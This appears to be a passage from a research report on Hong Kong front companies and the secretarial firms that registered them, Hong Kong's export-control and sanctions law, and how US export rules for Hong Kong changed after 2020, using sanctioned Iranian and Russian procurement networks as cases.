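In 2014 Emily Liu's sister, Liu Baojuan, hired Vfon as company secretary for Raytronic, which also used Vfon's address, Room 1605A. The next year she registered Raybeam through the same firm at the same address. In July 2017 the Treasury sanctioned Emily Liu, both companies and a third, Abascience Tech. Raytronic and Raybeam were later dissolved.

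Around the same time, Vfon began giving its address as Room 1605 instead of 1605A. In 2017 it also became the first secretary of Innovia, which supplied components used in Iranian missiles and radars. The Wisconsin Project does not say who formed Innovia or whether it hired Vfon before or after the July sanctions. Emily Liu's brother-in-law, Hou Xueyuan, was acting for Innovia by 2021, when he engaged Tenyan, down the hall in Office 4, as its secretary.

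Tenyan had other clients with Iranian connections. From 2021 to 2023 it provided a secretary and an address for Duling, the drone-parts company, which the Treasury put on the SDN List in February 2024. Duling belonged to a separate network led by an Iranian, Hamed Dehghan. Companies involved in diverting goods to Russia also used Tenyan. Office 4 was also an address for companies supporting the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry Russian oil outside the reach of sanctions.

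Vfon, by then called Shengang Business Secretary, declared itself dormant in 2023. Shortly before that, its owner, Zhong Weifang, had moved another of his firms, Jinzhong, into Vfon's office, Room 1605, where it took over Vfon's email address. Jinzhong thus replaced the secretarial firm much as one front company replaces another.

In 2024 Hou formed Micro Device to help supply Shiraz Electronics and chose Jinzhong as its secretary. Jinzhong also served Unico Shipping, which dates from 7 February 2024 according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*. In April Unico took over a ship, the *Shun Kai Xing*, which later that year carried machinery intended for Rayan Roshd Afzar. The Wisconsin Project does not describe Unico as one of Liu's companies; they are connected through the Iranian customer. OFAC lists Unico at a factory building in another part of Kowloon, so a supplier comparing addresses would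 not have linked it to Room 1605, but the filings that name its secretary show the link.

In June 2024, BIS put Office 4 on the Entity List as a high-diversion-risk address because of shipments to Russia. Nearly a month later, in July, Tenyan moved to another building in Mong Kok. Jinzhong left Room 1605 in January 2025 for Star House, near the Kowloon waterfront, and moved to a different unit there in February. BIS listed Rooms 1605A and 1605 in October 2025, nine months after Jinzhong had left and two years after Vfon had gone dormant.

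Jinzhong also resigned as secretary of the two sanctioned clients, leaving Unico about a month after the June 2025 sanctions and Micro Device about a month after the October sanctions.

### How much the firms knew

The Wisconsin Project calls the secretaries who registered Liu's companies "unscrupulous", which suggests that they knew what they were helping with or did not care. It also blames a "lack of due diligence", which suggests that they failed to check, something a firm could do without being unscrupulous.

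The evidence that a supplier knew what its clients were doing is strongest against Zhong Weifang's firms. Two of Vfon's clients were added to the SDN List on the same day in 2017 and then closed, and it would be surprising if Vfon, as their secretary, never learned why. Seven years later, another of Zhong's firms took on a company formed by Emily Liu's brother-in-law. The family's return suggests that it was at least satisfied with the service. Tenyan is open to a similar suspicion because its clients included companies from two separate Iranian networks and others involved with Russia.

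Yet each of these clients could have looked ordinary on the day it signed up. The Treasury did not sanction Liu Baojuan or Hou Xueyuan in 2017, so a search of its announcement would not have found their names. Hou's surname differs from Emily Liu's, and Liu Baojuan's is one of the most common in China. Both could have presented genuine identity documents and described a business in electronics. Vfon also took on Raytronic, Raybeam and Innovia before Hong Kong licensed secretarial firms and before the current customer checks applied to it.

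An ownership check might have revealed more at another of Liu's companies. According to Iran Watch, she owned Abascience's Hong Kong branch with Mohsen Parsajam and Farshad Hakemzadeh, who had both obtained military technology in China for Rayan Roshd Afzar. A careful secretary might have asked about them, but the Wisconsin Project does not identify Abascience's secretary.

The secretaries also did not see the trade. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says Duling bought millions of dollars' worth of Western aircraft parts while falsely naming another company, Yonghongan Trade Limited, as the purchaser. Duling's secretary would not have learned of those orders from the forms in the company's file.

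The numbers also support the more innocent explanation. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, counted more than 1,400 entities at the sixteen addresses that BIS listed in 2024, an average of nearly 90 each, and some addresses had hundreds. The six clients in the table are spread over three firms and ten years. More may be found, but even several times that number would be a small part of such a business. A firm that questioned each new client closely would spend unpaid hours on honest ones and might lose them to a nearby competitor.

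The moves and resignations do not show whether the firms knew what their clients were doing. Tenyan's departure within weeks of the listing looks like a reaction to it, but an honest firm would also have wanted to leave, because every client at a listed address faces new licence requirements. Jinzhong moved nine months before Room 1605 was listed, so it cannot have been reacting to that listing. It may have taken the listing of Office 4 as a warning, or simply found a better office. It may have resigned because it had just learned the truth about two clients, but it is equally possible that it had known all along and dropped them once they became a liability. OFAC sanctioned Unico partly under its programme against weapons of mass destruction, so Jinzhong also had a reason under Hong Kong's own law to leave.

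The safer conclusion is that the firms were careless. After 2017 Zhong's firms had good reason to examine any client connected with the Liu family, but the published record contains no sign that they did. Nor does it show that anyone at the three firms knew where the components were going. The difference between carelessness and knowledge may matter less in law than it seems, because the Registry's guideline treats knowledge as likely to include awareness of facts that would lead a reasonable person to make inquiries. This resembles the broad American definition in the EAR, so a firm that deliberately avoids asking cannot count on its ignorance as a defence.

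Bickett wants the United States and its allies to act against the service providers themselves, because people who lose one company often return to the same provider for another. The Liu family's dealings with Zhong's firms support that argument. But sanctions on a secretarial firm would force perhaps hundreds of lawful clients to find a new secretary and address at short notice, so the Treasury should have better evidence of intent than client lists and removal dates before it imposes them.

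Some of that evidence should exist, because a licensed firm must keep its customer files for at least five years after the relationship ends. The Registry's inspectors can demand those files, though none of the three firms appears among the disciplinary cases that the Registry highlighted between December 2023 and February 2026. Jinzhong's file on Micro Device should survive until late 2030. A note in it about Emily Liu or an Iranian customer would suggest that Jinzhong helped knowingly, whereas just a copy of Hou's identity card and the words "electronics trading" would suggest that it took the fee and asked nothing more.

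## The free port, the electronics trade and Hong Kong's own export law

"Electronics trading" is a believable business for a Hong Kong company because so much of the world's chip trade passes through the city. In 2024 Hong Kong exported US$220.1 billion of chips and related parts, about a fifth of the world total and more than Taiwan or mainland China, according to World's Top Exports' *Electronic Circuit Component Exports by Country*. Nearly all of these were re-exports, since Hong Kong makes hardly any chips itself. TrendEconomy's *World Merchandise Exports and Imports by Commodity (HS)* puts the city's chip imports in 2023 at US$202 billion, second only to the mainland's.

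### The size of the chip trade

The mainland is Hong Kong's biggest export market. Between January and May 2026 the city re-exported $124 billion worth of chips there, or 52 per cent of the mainland's chip imports. A decade earlier the share was about a third. These figures come from a Bloomberg review of official data, reported in The Next Web's *Hong Kong now handles more than half of China's chip imports* (2026).

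The AI boom has since pushed trade even higher. Hong Kong's total goods exports came to HK$5,240 billion in 2025, according to the Hong Kong government (2026). In October 2026 they reached HK$764.5 billion, 65.6 per cent more than a year earlier, and a government spokesperson credited AI-related electronics (Xinhua, *Hong Kong exports surge 65.6 pct year on year in October*, 2026).

The number of chips has grown less than their value. Memory chips made up about 15.7 per cent of Hong Kong's exports in the first five months of 2026, and their prices had risen sharply. *AI-Driven Surge Bolsters Hong Kong's Electronics Trade*, from the city's trade promotion council (HKTDC), attributes a significant part of the growth to prices. Some chips also appear in the statistics more than once. The mainland supplies about 40 per cent of the chips Hong Kong handles, and a chip packaged in a mainland plant,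 sold to a Hong Kong trader and bought by a mainland factory crosses the border twice.

The totals do not show how many of these chips needed a US licence. Hong Kong has bought more American-made chips since Washington tightened its rules in 2025, many of them through third countries. Bloomberg thinks these are probably models outside the restrictions, but the trade data do not identify models.

### Why a small order looks ordinary

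Chips are light and valuable, and their prices can change quickly, so they often travel by air. A chipmaker can send them on one of the frequent cargo flights to Hong Kong and store them there until a buyer appears. The factories of Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, are a short truck ride across the border. Michael Li, of a Hong Kong merchants' association, told Bloomberg that Singapore cannot match Hong Kong as an air hub for this trade, because the mainland has stricter controls on electronics carried by air.

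Hong Kong is a free port with no import tariffs or value-added tax, so a trader who imports chips and sells them abroad the next day has no duty to pay or reclaim. StateWatch notes that companies pay only 8.25 per cent tax on their first HK$2 million of profit and 16.5 per cent on the rest. For most goods, traders have 14 days after a shipment to file the import or export declaration, so the government often learns what a shipment contained after it has left. Hong Kong also has no exchange controls, which makes it easy to pay foreign suppliers and is one reason mainland firms may prefer to buy through a Hong Kong intermediary.

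Authorised distributors and independent brokers supply this market. The distributors buy from chipmakers under contracts that usually restrict resale. The brokers will buy from almost anyone, including other brokers and factories with surplus stock, and they are useful to honest manufacturers that need a discontinued part or cannot wait months for a new one. A batch of chips can change hands several times without leaving its Hong Kong warehouse, and each sale makes it harder for the chipmaker to trace. Reuters asked Nvidia about its Jetson modules, small computers that Ukraine has found in Russian drones and that many second-hand dealers sell. Nvidia replied that it could not track its products after selling them.

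The invented $60,000 order from Example Trading Limited therefore looks to the distributor in Texas like thousands of others. At the 2023 rate, Hong Kong imports that value of chips about every nine seconds. The illicit trade is also small compared with the lawful trade. Bickett found that Hong Kong companies shipped common high priority items worth $750 million to Russia in the last five months of 2023. Even if every item had been a chip, the shipments would have equalled less than 1 per cent of the city's chip imports over a similar period.

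Bickett complains that sellers ask few questions about shipments to Hong Kong because they still see it as a reliable trading partner. Sellers would learn more by visiting a buyer's address than by asking questions. Reuters visited industrial buildings near the Kwai Chung container port, a sensible location for a trading firm, to look for companies listed in customs records as shippers to Russia, and found shuttered offices. The address of one company, Align Trading, was a mouldy room stacked with hundreds of letters from the Companies Registry.

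### What needs a Hong Kong licence

Hong Kong has its own export control law. The government's policy is to let goods flow freely, but the Trade and Industry Department gives several reasons for exceptions, including the need "to secure Hong Kong's access to high technology products". Foreign governments would be less willing to let advanced chips go to a city that placed no controls on them.

The law covers "strategic commodities", which include munitions and many dual-use goods. A trader needs one licence to bring a listed item into Hong Kong and another to send it out, whatever its origin or destination. Transhipment, the transfer of goods from one ship or aircraft to another, counts as both an import and an export. Goods that stay on board while passing through usually need no licence unless they are among the most sensitive items. The Trade and Industry Department issues the licences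 and normally decides a straightforward application in two and a half working days.

Hong Kong's export law is stricter than US law in one respect, because a listed chip needs a Hong Kong licence even if it is going to France. But US rules can restrict an unlisted chip because of its buyer or use, while Hong Kong does this only where weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them are involved.

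Hong Kong takes its list of controlled goods from the international regimes against the spread of weapons. The latest update took effect on 30 May 2025, according to the Trade and Industry Department's *Strategic Trade Controls Circular No. 5/2025* (2025). One of the regimes is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which more than 40 countries agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Russia is a member and the group works by consensus, so the list is unlikely to include a control aimed at Russia.

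The list covers certain high-performance or unusually robust chips, such as some programmable logic devices, and many chips that encrypt information, but it leaves out a great many others. The Trade and Industry Department's *Commonly Not-Controlled Integrated Circuits, Electronic Components and Equipment* (2025) names common resistors, capacitors and diodes, along with various integrated circuits that are not hardened against radiation, as goods that normally need no licence.

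### One order under two laws

Example Trading breaks US law when it sends its 10,000 microcontrollers from Texas on to a maker of guidance units in Moscow without a US licence. Whether it also breaks Hong Kong law depends on the weapon the units will guide. Even ordinary microcontrollers need a Hong Kong licence if that weapon is a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead.

If the units are for a conventional artillery shell and the microcontrollers are of a common type, Hong Kong requires no licence. Example Trading could write "Moscow" on its export declaration without committing an offence in Hong Kong, though it would still have to lie to the distributor in Texas.

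Hong Kong's rules have a different gap for AI computers because of how they measure speed. The Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* requires a licence for a computer whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. To calculate this, a trader takes how many trillion 64-bit calculations each processor can perform per second, multiplies that by 0.9 for a "vector processor" or 0.3 for any other type, and adds up the results.

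Scientists use 64-bit numbers for precise work such as weather simulation. AI systems mostly use much shorter numbers, which the formula leaves out. Nvidia rates its H100 accelerator at up to 67 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, so a server with eight of them scores about 161 (8 × 67 × 0.3) and needs a Hong Kong licence. The later B300 is far better at AI work, but Nvidia removed most of its 64-bit capacity, leaving little more than one trillion 64-bit calculations a second. A server with eight B300s scores about 3, or 9 with the higher multiplier, so it would need no licence as a computer, though another feature, such as encryption, might bring it under a different part of the list. US rules count the shorter calculations and restrict both servers.

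### Investigations and fines

The Hong Kong Customs and Excise Department is the only agency that enforces these rules. A trader who imports or exports a listed item without a licence faces up to two years in prison and a fine of HK$500,000 in a magistrates' court. A higher court can impose up to seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. The trader also loses any goods that customs officers seize, and the Trade and Industry Department can refuse to issue further licences.

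In 2025 customs officers completed 453 investigations and prosecuted 20 people or companies in 17 cases. The fines came to HK$310,500 in total, or about HK$18,000 (US$2,300) a case. The department highlights six cases since the start of 2020:

| Date of fine | Goods | Unlicensed trade | Total fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | One package of gyroscope equipment | From France, then to the mainland | HK$100,000 |
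| November 2024 | 241 radar power transistors | To the mainland | HK$36,000 |
| October 2023 | 4,150 processors | To the mainland | HK$70,000 |
| June 2022 | One network testing set | To the mainland | HK$68,289 |
| March 2021 | 150 kg of a chemical solvent | From Iran, then to Ukraine | HK$136,000 |
| October 2020 | More than 12,000 integrated circuits | From Malaysia and to the mainland | HK$108,000 |

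Five of the six cases involved exports to the mainland, so Hong Kong enforces its licensing rules on trade with the rest of China. But the fines are small. The largest on the department's list, which goes back to 2010, was HK$602,100 for sending 779,000 encryption-related chips to the mainland without a licence, or less than one Hong Kong dollar a chip. Many of the older cases involve similar chips, including ones for Bluetooth, and may have been paperwork errors rather than attempts to supply chips for weapons.

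None of the highlighted cases concerns goods sent to Russia or Iran. This is only weak evidence that customs officers ignore that trade, because many of the chips involved do not need a Hong Kong licence.

Customs officers can find hidden chips when a shipment breaks other laws. Lo reports in *Hong Kong customs makes record HK$1.5 billion seizure of smuggled goods* that officers made what was then their largest haul when they seized goods bound for the mainland through Singapore, including HK$1.2 billion of new integrated circuits. The smugglers stood to avoid more than HK$600 million in tariffs. The Standard's *Customs seizes suspected smuggled electronic goods worth about 355m* reports that customs intercepted four vessels carrying integrated circuits and other electronics, three of them bound for Korea, Thailand and Malaysia. Customs has much less reason to stop a front company that declares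 its chips correctly and ships them openly.

### United Nations sanctions only

In October 2022, a yacht belonging to Alexei Mordashov, a Russian businessman under Western sanctions, arrived in Hong Kong. When asked about it, Hong Kong's Chief Executive, John Lee, said the city would follow United Nations sanctions but not those that other countries impose on their own. According to StateWatch, he argued that such unilateral sanctions "lack legal basis" in the city.

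The government has kept to that position. In mid-2024 Reuters, drawing on US data and Bickett's research, asked it about goods passing through Hong Kong to Russia. The government did not answer the questions about the shipments, but said it did not implement other countries' unilateral sanctions and had no legal authority to act on them. It added that it was "enforcing vigorously" UN Security Council sanctions, including those on North Korea, as China's foreign ministry instructed.

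The Hong Kong government bases its legal reasoning on Beijing's responsibility for the city's foreign affairs. Under the city's United Nations Sanctions Ordinance, China's foreign ministry tells Hong Kong which Security Council sanctions to apply, and the city then makes regulations to enforce them. The ordinance has no similar procedure for sanctions imposed by the US Treasury or the European Union. Officials would have no basis in Hong Kong law for seizing a cargo only because its owner was on the Treasury's SDN List.

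This is an accurate description of the law, and the policy is not unusual. Few governments enforce another country's sanctions simply because that country asks, and the EU has long forbidden its own companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba. But Russia can veto any Security Council resolution against itself, so a policy of enforcing only UN sanctions predictably leaves Hong Kong with no sanctions on Russia to enforce.

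A government can also restrict exports under its own law without waiting for the UN. Singapore, another free port, did so in 2022 when it banned exports of certain electronics and computers to Russia. Hong Kong has less freedom to do the same because it does not run its own foreign policy. Adding ordinary chips to its strategic list would not work well, because every shipment would then need a licence, including the billions of dollars' worth that go to legitimate factories. Hong Kong would need a rule aimed at particular destinations, and it seems very unlikely to adopt one against Russia without Beijing's approval.

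StateWatch and Bickett also dispute that Hong Kong enforces UN sanctions properly, and accuse it of failing for years to act against North Korea's evasion of them. If they are right, the government's legal argument does not fully explain the gap in enforcement.

### Did the statement invite evasion?

Bickett says that Lee's statement gave a "green light" to people who wanted to set up companies in Hong Kong to evade sanctions. StateWatch similarly says that the statement created favourable conditions for illicit business. These claims are reasonable, because a Russian importer choosing between several cities would value a public assurance that one of them would leave him alone.

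Bickett's own figures, however, show that the chip trade with Russia had recovered before the statement could have had much effect. Hong Kong's chip exports to Russia fell after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but by October, when Lee spoke, they were nearly double their pre-war level. Buyers must have placed many of those orders earlier, because the companies handling them needed time to find suppliers and arrange freight.

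The ages of the companies support the same conclusion. In StateWatch's sample of Hong Kong suppliers to Russia, 38 per cent were formed after the invasion. The other 62 per cent already existed, so they cannot have been formed in response to Lee's statement. Some of the newer companies may have been, but the 38 per cent also includes any formed in the eight months between the invasion and the statement.

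Trade later fell, though the policy did not change. A US Commerce Department official told Reuters that shipments of common high priority items through Hong Kong dropped 28 per cent between January and May 2024, compared with 19 per cent for the rest of China. The official, who would not be named or share the full data, credited US enforcement and talks with manufacturers. StateWatch reports that Hong Kong's largest banks were refusing payments from Russia that year, after US Treasury officials visited and warned that the banks could lose access to the American market.

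The statement probably reassured people already in the trade and may have attracted some newcomers. It did not start the trade, and it could not protect traders from pressure on their banks and suppliers. Lee was describing existing law, under which a Hong Kong company could already ship an unlisted chip to Moscow without breaking the city's export rules.

### The European Union's customs agreements

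European chips also reach Russia through Hong Kong, so EU customs officers have their own reason to want the city's help. The EU has separate customs agreements with Hong Kong and China. StateWatch considers the Hong Kong agreement much looser, which it attributes to the city's old reputation as a reliable trading partner.

According to StateWatch, the EU's agreement with China aims to improve cooperation, while the one with Hong Kong only requires the two sides to make sharing trade information easier. The difference matters most when European officers suspect fraud. The agreement with China requires the authorities to help prevent and investigate fraud, and to check whether documents such as invoices and certificates of origin are genuine. It also lets EU officials obtain information directly from the Chinese authorities. Under the Hong Kong agreement, as StateWatch reads it, the city only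 has to provide relevant information when asked.

Suppose Example Trading had bought its chips from a Dutch distributor and supported its story about kitchen appliances with a forged factory invoice. Dutch customs could ask Hong Kong what it knew about the company, but could not require Hong Kong to find out whether the invoice was real.

StateWatch argues that Russian buyers have exploited this difference. The difference can explain only part of Hong Kong's appeal, because the stricter agreement has not kept mainland companies out of the trade. The US official who described the fall in shipments still called China "our number one concern". European officers also would not always need Hong Kong to verify a document. If Example Trading had openly declared its onward shipment to Moscow, a copy of that declaration would be enough to expose the diversion, as long as the Dutch knew which company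 to ask about.

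## How US law treated Hong Kong before and after 2020

The United States used to treat Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Until 2020, an American company could send certain chips to Hong Kong without applying for a licence, but needed one to send the same chips to Shenzhen. The US government ended that difference within seven months, though companies in Hong Kong kept buying controlled chips for Russia, Iran and the mainland.

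### The Hong Kong Policy Act

The legal basis for treating Hong Kong separately was the *United States-Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992*, which became law almost five years before Britain handed the city back on 1 July 1997. Under its central provision, US laws would apply to Hong Kong after the handover in the same way as before.

The president could end this treatment under any particular law by executive order if he found that Hong Kong was "not sufficiently autonomous" to justify it. He could restore it if the city regained enough autonomy.

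In another part of the act, Congress declared that the United States should continue to support Hong Kong's access to sensitive technologies for as long as it was satisfied that the city protected them from improper use or export. These were technologies controlled by COCOM, the committee through which Western allies restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. The declaration was only a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that does not bind the president. The act let the president suspend Hong Kong's separate treatment only for a loss of autonomy, not for a leak of technology.

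In 1992 the US government judged Hong Kong's export controls effective enough that exporters could send most COCOM-controlled dual-use goods there without a licence.

### What separate treatment meant for a chip

BIS's Commerce Country Chart has a row for each country and a column for each reason for control. An X where they meet means the sale needs a licence.

An exporter who finds an X may still be able to use a licence exception, which lets them ship under stated conditions without applying to BIS. Many exceptions depend on which group BIS has put the destination country in. Before 2020, Hong Kong was in Country Group B, for places that raised no national security concern, while China was in Group D with Russia and Venezuela. *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Hong Kong* (Ford, 2020), which Ford wrote as a senior State Department official, describes the consequences.

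One licence exception, GBS, covered shipments of many controlled goods to Group B countries. Another, Strategic Trade Authorization, allowed exports of some dual-use and military items without a licence for each sale. A third, Additional Permissive Reexports (APR), let Hong Kong traders re-export certain goods controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, even to countries of national security concern. According to Ford, Hong Kong could receive some items that Americans could not send directly to the mainland, and could potentially re-export some of them there lawfully. Because nobody had to apply for a licence for these shipments, US officials often did not know about them.

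However, an exporter who knew the goods were going on to the mainland had to apply the rules for China. BIS's *Hong Kong*, a guidance page still online in December 2020, made this clear. A false statement about the final destination was already useful before 2020, because an order for a factory in Hong Kong could ship under an exception that was not available for a factory in Shenzhen.

The same page suggested that exporters look up Hong Kong customers in the city's companies register, although the register does not show whom a nominee represents.

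### Worries about diversion before 2020

BIS had evidence of diversion at least six years before it ended Hong Kong's separate treatment. In *Controls on Electronic Commodities; Exports and Reexports to Hong Kong* (2014), the agency reported that an analysis of trade information had found goods controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement entering Hong Kong and leaving again in breach of both Hong Kong's export law and the EAR.

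Until December 2014, the chart required no licence to send goods to Hong Kong if they fell under column "NS 2", the milder of its two national security columns, which covers a wide range of controlled chips. That month BIS added an X for Hong Kong to show that a licence was now required. It presented the change as a way to help the city's government track such goods, since a Hong Kong importer would need a local licence too.

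The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected about thirty more licence applications a year, very few for a port of Hong Kong's size. One likely reason is that licence exceptions such as GBS still covered many of the chips in that column of the Commerce Country Chart. From 2014, these exceptions, rather than the chart, accounted for most of the difference between how Hong Kong and the mainland were treated for controlled chips.

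BIS tried again in January 2017, this time by requiring Hong Kong trade documents. From 19 April that year, anyone using a BIS licence or licence exception to send Hong Kong an item controlled under one of the international regimes first had to obtain a copy of the Hong Kong import licence. If the city did not require one, a written statement from its government was enough. A trader re-exporting such an item from Hong Kong needed the corresponding export document. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department informed local traders in a circular.

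The rule was an unusual use of American law because it made compliance with Hong Kong's export law a condition of using an American export permission. The law firm Akin Gump's *New Requirements for Exports and Reexports to and from Hong Kong* points out that the rule added no burden for anyone who already obeyed that law.

BIS confirmed in *Revised China/Hong Kong Recordkeeping Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that the rule still applied two months after Hong Kong lost its separate status. The part covering BIS licences was still in force in July 2026, according to *Hong Kong import and export licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated text of its regulations.

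The rule has two weaknesses as a defence against front companies. It does not cover EAR99 items or those that only the United States controls, which include most of the ordinary chips that Russia and Iran buy. It also does not require an American seller to see the Hong Kong export licence if someone else sends the goods on. That duty falls on the party in Hong Kong, which is the one most likely to be lying if the goods are being diverted.

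### May to December 2020

On 21 May 2020 a spokesperson for China's National People's Congress announced that the legislature would consider authorising national security legislation for Hong Kong. Six days later Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, certified to Congress that the city no longer deserved the treatment it had received before July 1997. A 2019 amendment to the Hong Kong Policy Act required him to report every year on whether it did. On 29 May President Donald Trump said his administration would begin revoking the city's separate treatment.

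Export rules first changed a month later, as China was imposing the security law. On 29 June the State Department halted exports of American defence equipment to Hong Kong, according to EY's *US Government suspends defense exports and EAR export license exceptions* (2020). On 30 June BIS suspended every licence exception that gave Hong Kong better terms than the mainland, with immediate effect (*Suspension of License Exceptions for Hong Kong*, 2020).

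A formal rule followed on 31 July. BIS's *Revision to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) names thirteen exceptions, including GBS, APR and Strategic Trade Authorization, as well as parts of the exceptions for gift parcels and travellers' baggage. Goods already on their way on 30 June could continue. American employers had until 28 August to get licences for Hong Kong staff who worked with controlled technology. They needed these licences because US law can treat showing such technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country.

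Trump signed Executive Order 13936 on 14 July, using his power under the 1992 act to suspend Hong Kong's separate treatment under several laws, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The order gave government departments fifteen days to start changing their regulations. BIS finished its part on 23 December with *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020).

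### What the December rule removed and kept

BIS deleted Hong Kong's row from the Commerce Country Chart and took the city out of Country Group B. It deleted nearly all the references to Hong Kong rather than adding the city's name to Group D, so that "China" in the regulations now included it (Wysong, Schommer and colleagues, 2020, *Hong Kong Removed as a Separate Destination from China Under the EAR*).

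This extended to Hong Kong several restrictions that had applied only to the mainland. Exporters now needed a licence to send certain microprocessors to military users in Hong Kong, and wider rules on military users in China also took effect there. Licence requirements for foreign-made products of American technology grew. Hong Kong came under the US arms embargo on China, and BIS began to judge licence applications for the city by some of the policies it used for the mainland. BIS also moved the Hong Kong companies on its Entity List to the section for China.

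Some differences between Hong Kong and the mainland remained. Exporters applying for a licence to ship to the mainland may need an end-user statement issued by the Chinese government. They do not need one for Hong Kong, although BIS can ask for similar documents. The 2017 rule on Hong Kong licences also stayed in force. Exporters might still have to enter "Hong Kong" as the destination on their electronic declarations, even though the licensing rules for China applied. BIS kept these provisions because the city still has its own customs and export control systems, and said that none of the provisions gave Hong Kong preferential treatment.

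Hong Kong companies also became eligible for BIS's list of validated end users, a possible advantage because approved customers can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

BIS said it made the change because the security law had undermined Hong Kong's autonomy, which made it more likely that sensitive goods would reach unauthorised users in China, or destinations such as Iran or North Korea. The US government found that it could no longer distinguish between sending controlled goods to Hong Kong and to the mainland. BIS did not name Russia as a destination of concern.

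### The same order in 2019, 2020 and 2021

The analog-to-digital converter, a chip that BIS treated differently for the two places, shows the effect most clearly. It turns a continuous signal, such as a radio wave, into numbers that a computer can process. Mobile phone base stations and military radars both use fast, precise converters. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) sets the limits. A converter that expresses each measurement in 16 bits is controlled if it takes more than 65 million measurements a second.

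Suppose a Hong Kong trader orders 100 such converters, each capable of 250 million measurements a second, from an American distributor for $10,000. The trader says they are for civilian base stations, and the distributor has no reason to doubt this.

In 2019 the distributor finds the converter in the list's entry for controlled electronics, number 3A001. BIS's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) shows that the NS 2 control then applied to the whole entry. The chart has an X for Hong Kong in the NS 2 column, so the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. The GBS exception covers these converters when they go to Group B, which includes Hong Kong. The distributor obtains a copy of the trader's Hong Kong import licence and ships the chips without applying to BIS. If the buyer were in Shenzhen, the distributor would have to apply for a licence and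 wait.

The trader might then be able to send the converters on to Shenzhen legally. The APR exception covered re-exports from Hong Kong of many goods controlled for national security reasons, as long as the city's government had authorised the export. BIS would not have reviewed either shipment in advance.

In October 2020 Hong Kong still has its own row on the chart, with the same X. But BIS has suspended the GBS exception for the city, so the distributor must apply for a licence. BIS can ask who will use the converters and refuse the licence if the answer is unconvincing. The APR exception no longer allows re-export from Hong Kong either.

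In 2021 the distributor checks China's row on the Commerce Country Chart, because Hong Kong no longer has its own. The sale still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews the application under its policies for China. The trader still has to supply a copy of the Hong Kong import licence.

The distributor needed a licence for this order from 30 June. The December rule, almost six months later, made that change permanent and altered how BIS would judge the application.

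### An AI accelerator and an ordinary microcontroller

Ending Hong Kong's separate treatment made little difference to accelerator sales at first, because in 2021 an American company could generally sell even the best accelerators to civilian customers in both Hong Kong and the mainland without a licence.

In October 2022 BIS introduced licence requirements for sending the most powerful accelerators to China, and a year later it tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 rule covered Hong Kong from the start because BIS had stopped treating it as a separate destination under the EAR in December 2020. Macau, China's other special administrative region, was still a separate destination, so BIS had to extend the rule to it in January 2023. If Hong Kong had also still been separate, BIS would have had to name it too, or leave an obvious way round the new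 controls.

The microcontrollers that Example Trading Limited ordered from Texas in the invented sale are a different case. Many ordinary chips are either EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. When BIS last revised Hong Kong's row, in 2014, it left the anti-terrorism columns blank. A kitchen appliance factory in the city could therefore buy such chips without a US licence in 2019.

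The current chart gives the same result. It has no row for Hong Kong, and China's row has no X for anti-terrorism either. The International Trade Administration's *Hong Kong Country Commercial Guide*, the US government's advice for exporters, says that items that need a licence for China also need one for Hong Kong. An item that a civilian buyer in Shenzhen can receive without a licence can therefore go to a similar buyer in Hong Kong without one. BIS's separate restrictions on military users and uses would not cover the appliance makers that Example Trading describes to its supplier.

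The United States imposed broad controls on exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The eCFR lists the sanctions on Russian industry in a separate part of the EAR, outside the usual chart. Exporting the same microcontroller to Moscow now requires a licence, which is why Example Trading used a cover story about kitchen appliances.

| Chip, for a civilian buyer | To Hong Kong | To mainland China |
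|---|---|---|
| Fast converter, 2019 | No licence, under an exception | Licence |
| Fast converter, October 2020 | Licence | Licence |
| Fast converter, 2021 | Licence | Licence |
| Most powerful AI accelerators, since October 2022 | Licence | Licence |
| Ordinary microcontroller, throughout | No licence | No licence |

### Why the front companies stayed

The table suggests an answer for the Russian and Iranian trade. In 2020 the United States began treating Hong Kong like the mainland, but it had never barred sales of ordinary chips to the mainland. American companies sell them to Chinese factories in enormous numbers, so the change did not stop such sales to Hong Kong. Nor did it address the later, illegal step of sending the chips on to Russia.

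The Iranian cases are a fair test of whether front companies depended on Hong Kong's special status, because they span the 2020 change. The United States restricted exports to Iran long before 2020, so a front company that sent American components there needed a US licence both before and after. Innovia, one of the companies in Emily Liu's network, was in business before the change and hired a new company secretary in 2021. Duling began using the same secretarial firm that year. If these companies had depended on the special status, some of them should have closed or moved in 2020 or soon after, but they kept renewing the arrangements they needed to stay in the city.

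These few companies were chosen because the US government caught them. They show that a network could survive the change, but not how many others gave up. Companies buying fast converters for the mainland had more to lose, and some may have closed without outsiders noticing. A company that had bought under a licence exception would have left no application with BIS.

The Russian trade is a weaker test because the largest controls on Russia came more than a year after Hong Kong lost its separate status. Most of the companies that shipped ordinary chips to Moscow in 2023 were breaking rules that had not existed in 2019, so there is no earlier period of similar smuggling to compare them with. The 2020 changes did not require American distributors to get a new licence to sell to a Hong Kong company that claimed to supply civilian factories.

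Equal treatment with the mainland explains why Hong Kong remained usable, but the city's company law, free movement of money, huge chip trade and narrow export controls better explain why buyers preferred it to Shenzhen. The United States could not change any of these by amending the EAR.

Accelerators require a licence for both Hong Kong and mainland China, but the trade has continued anyway. A front company can evade the requirement by hiding the destination, so that nobody applies for a licence and the seller doesn't realise one is needed. The 2020 change probably did affect this trade, since it stopped smugglers from buying accelerators openly for a Hong Kong address and pushed them towards more elaborate cover stories involving other countries.

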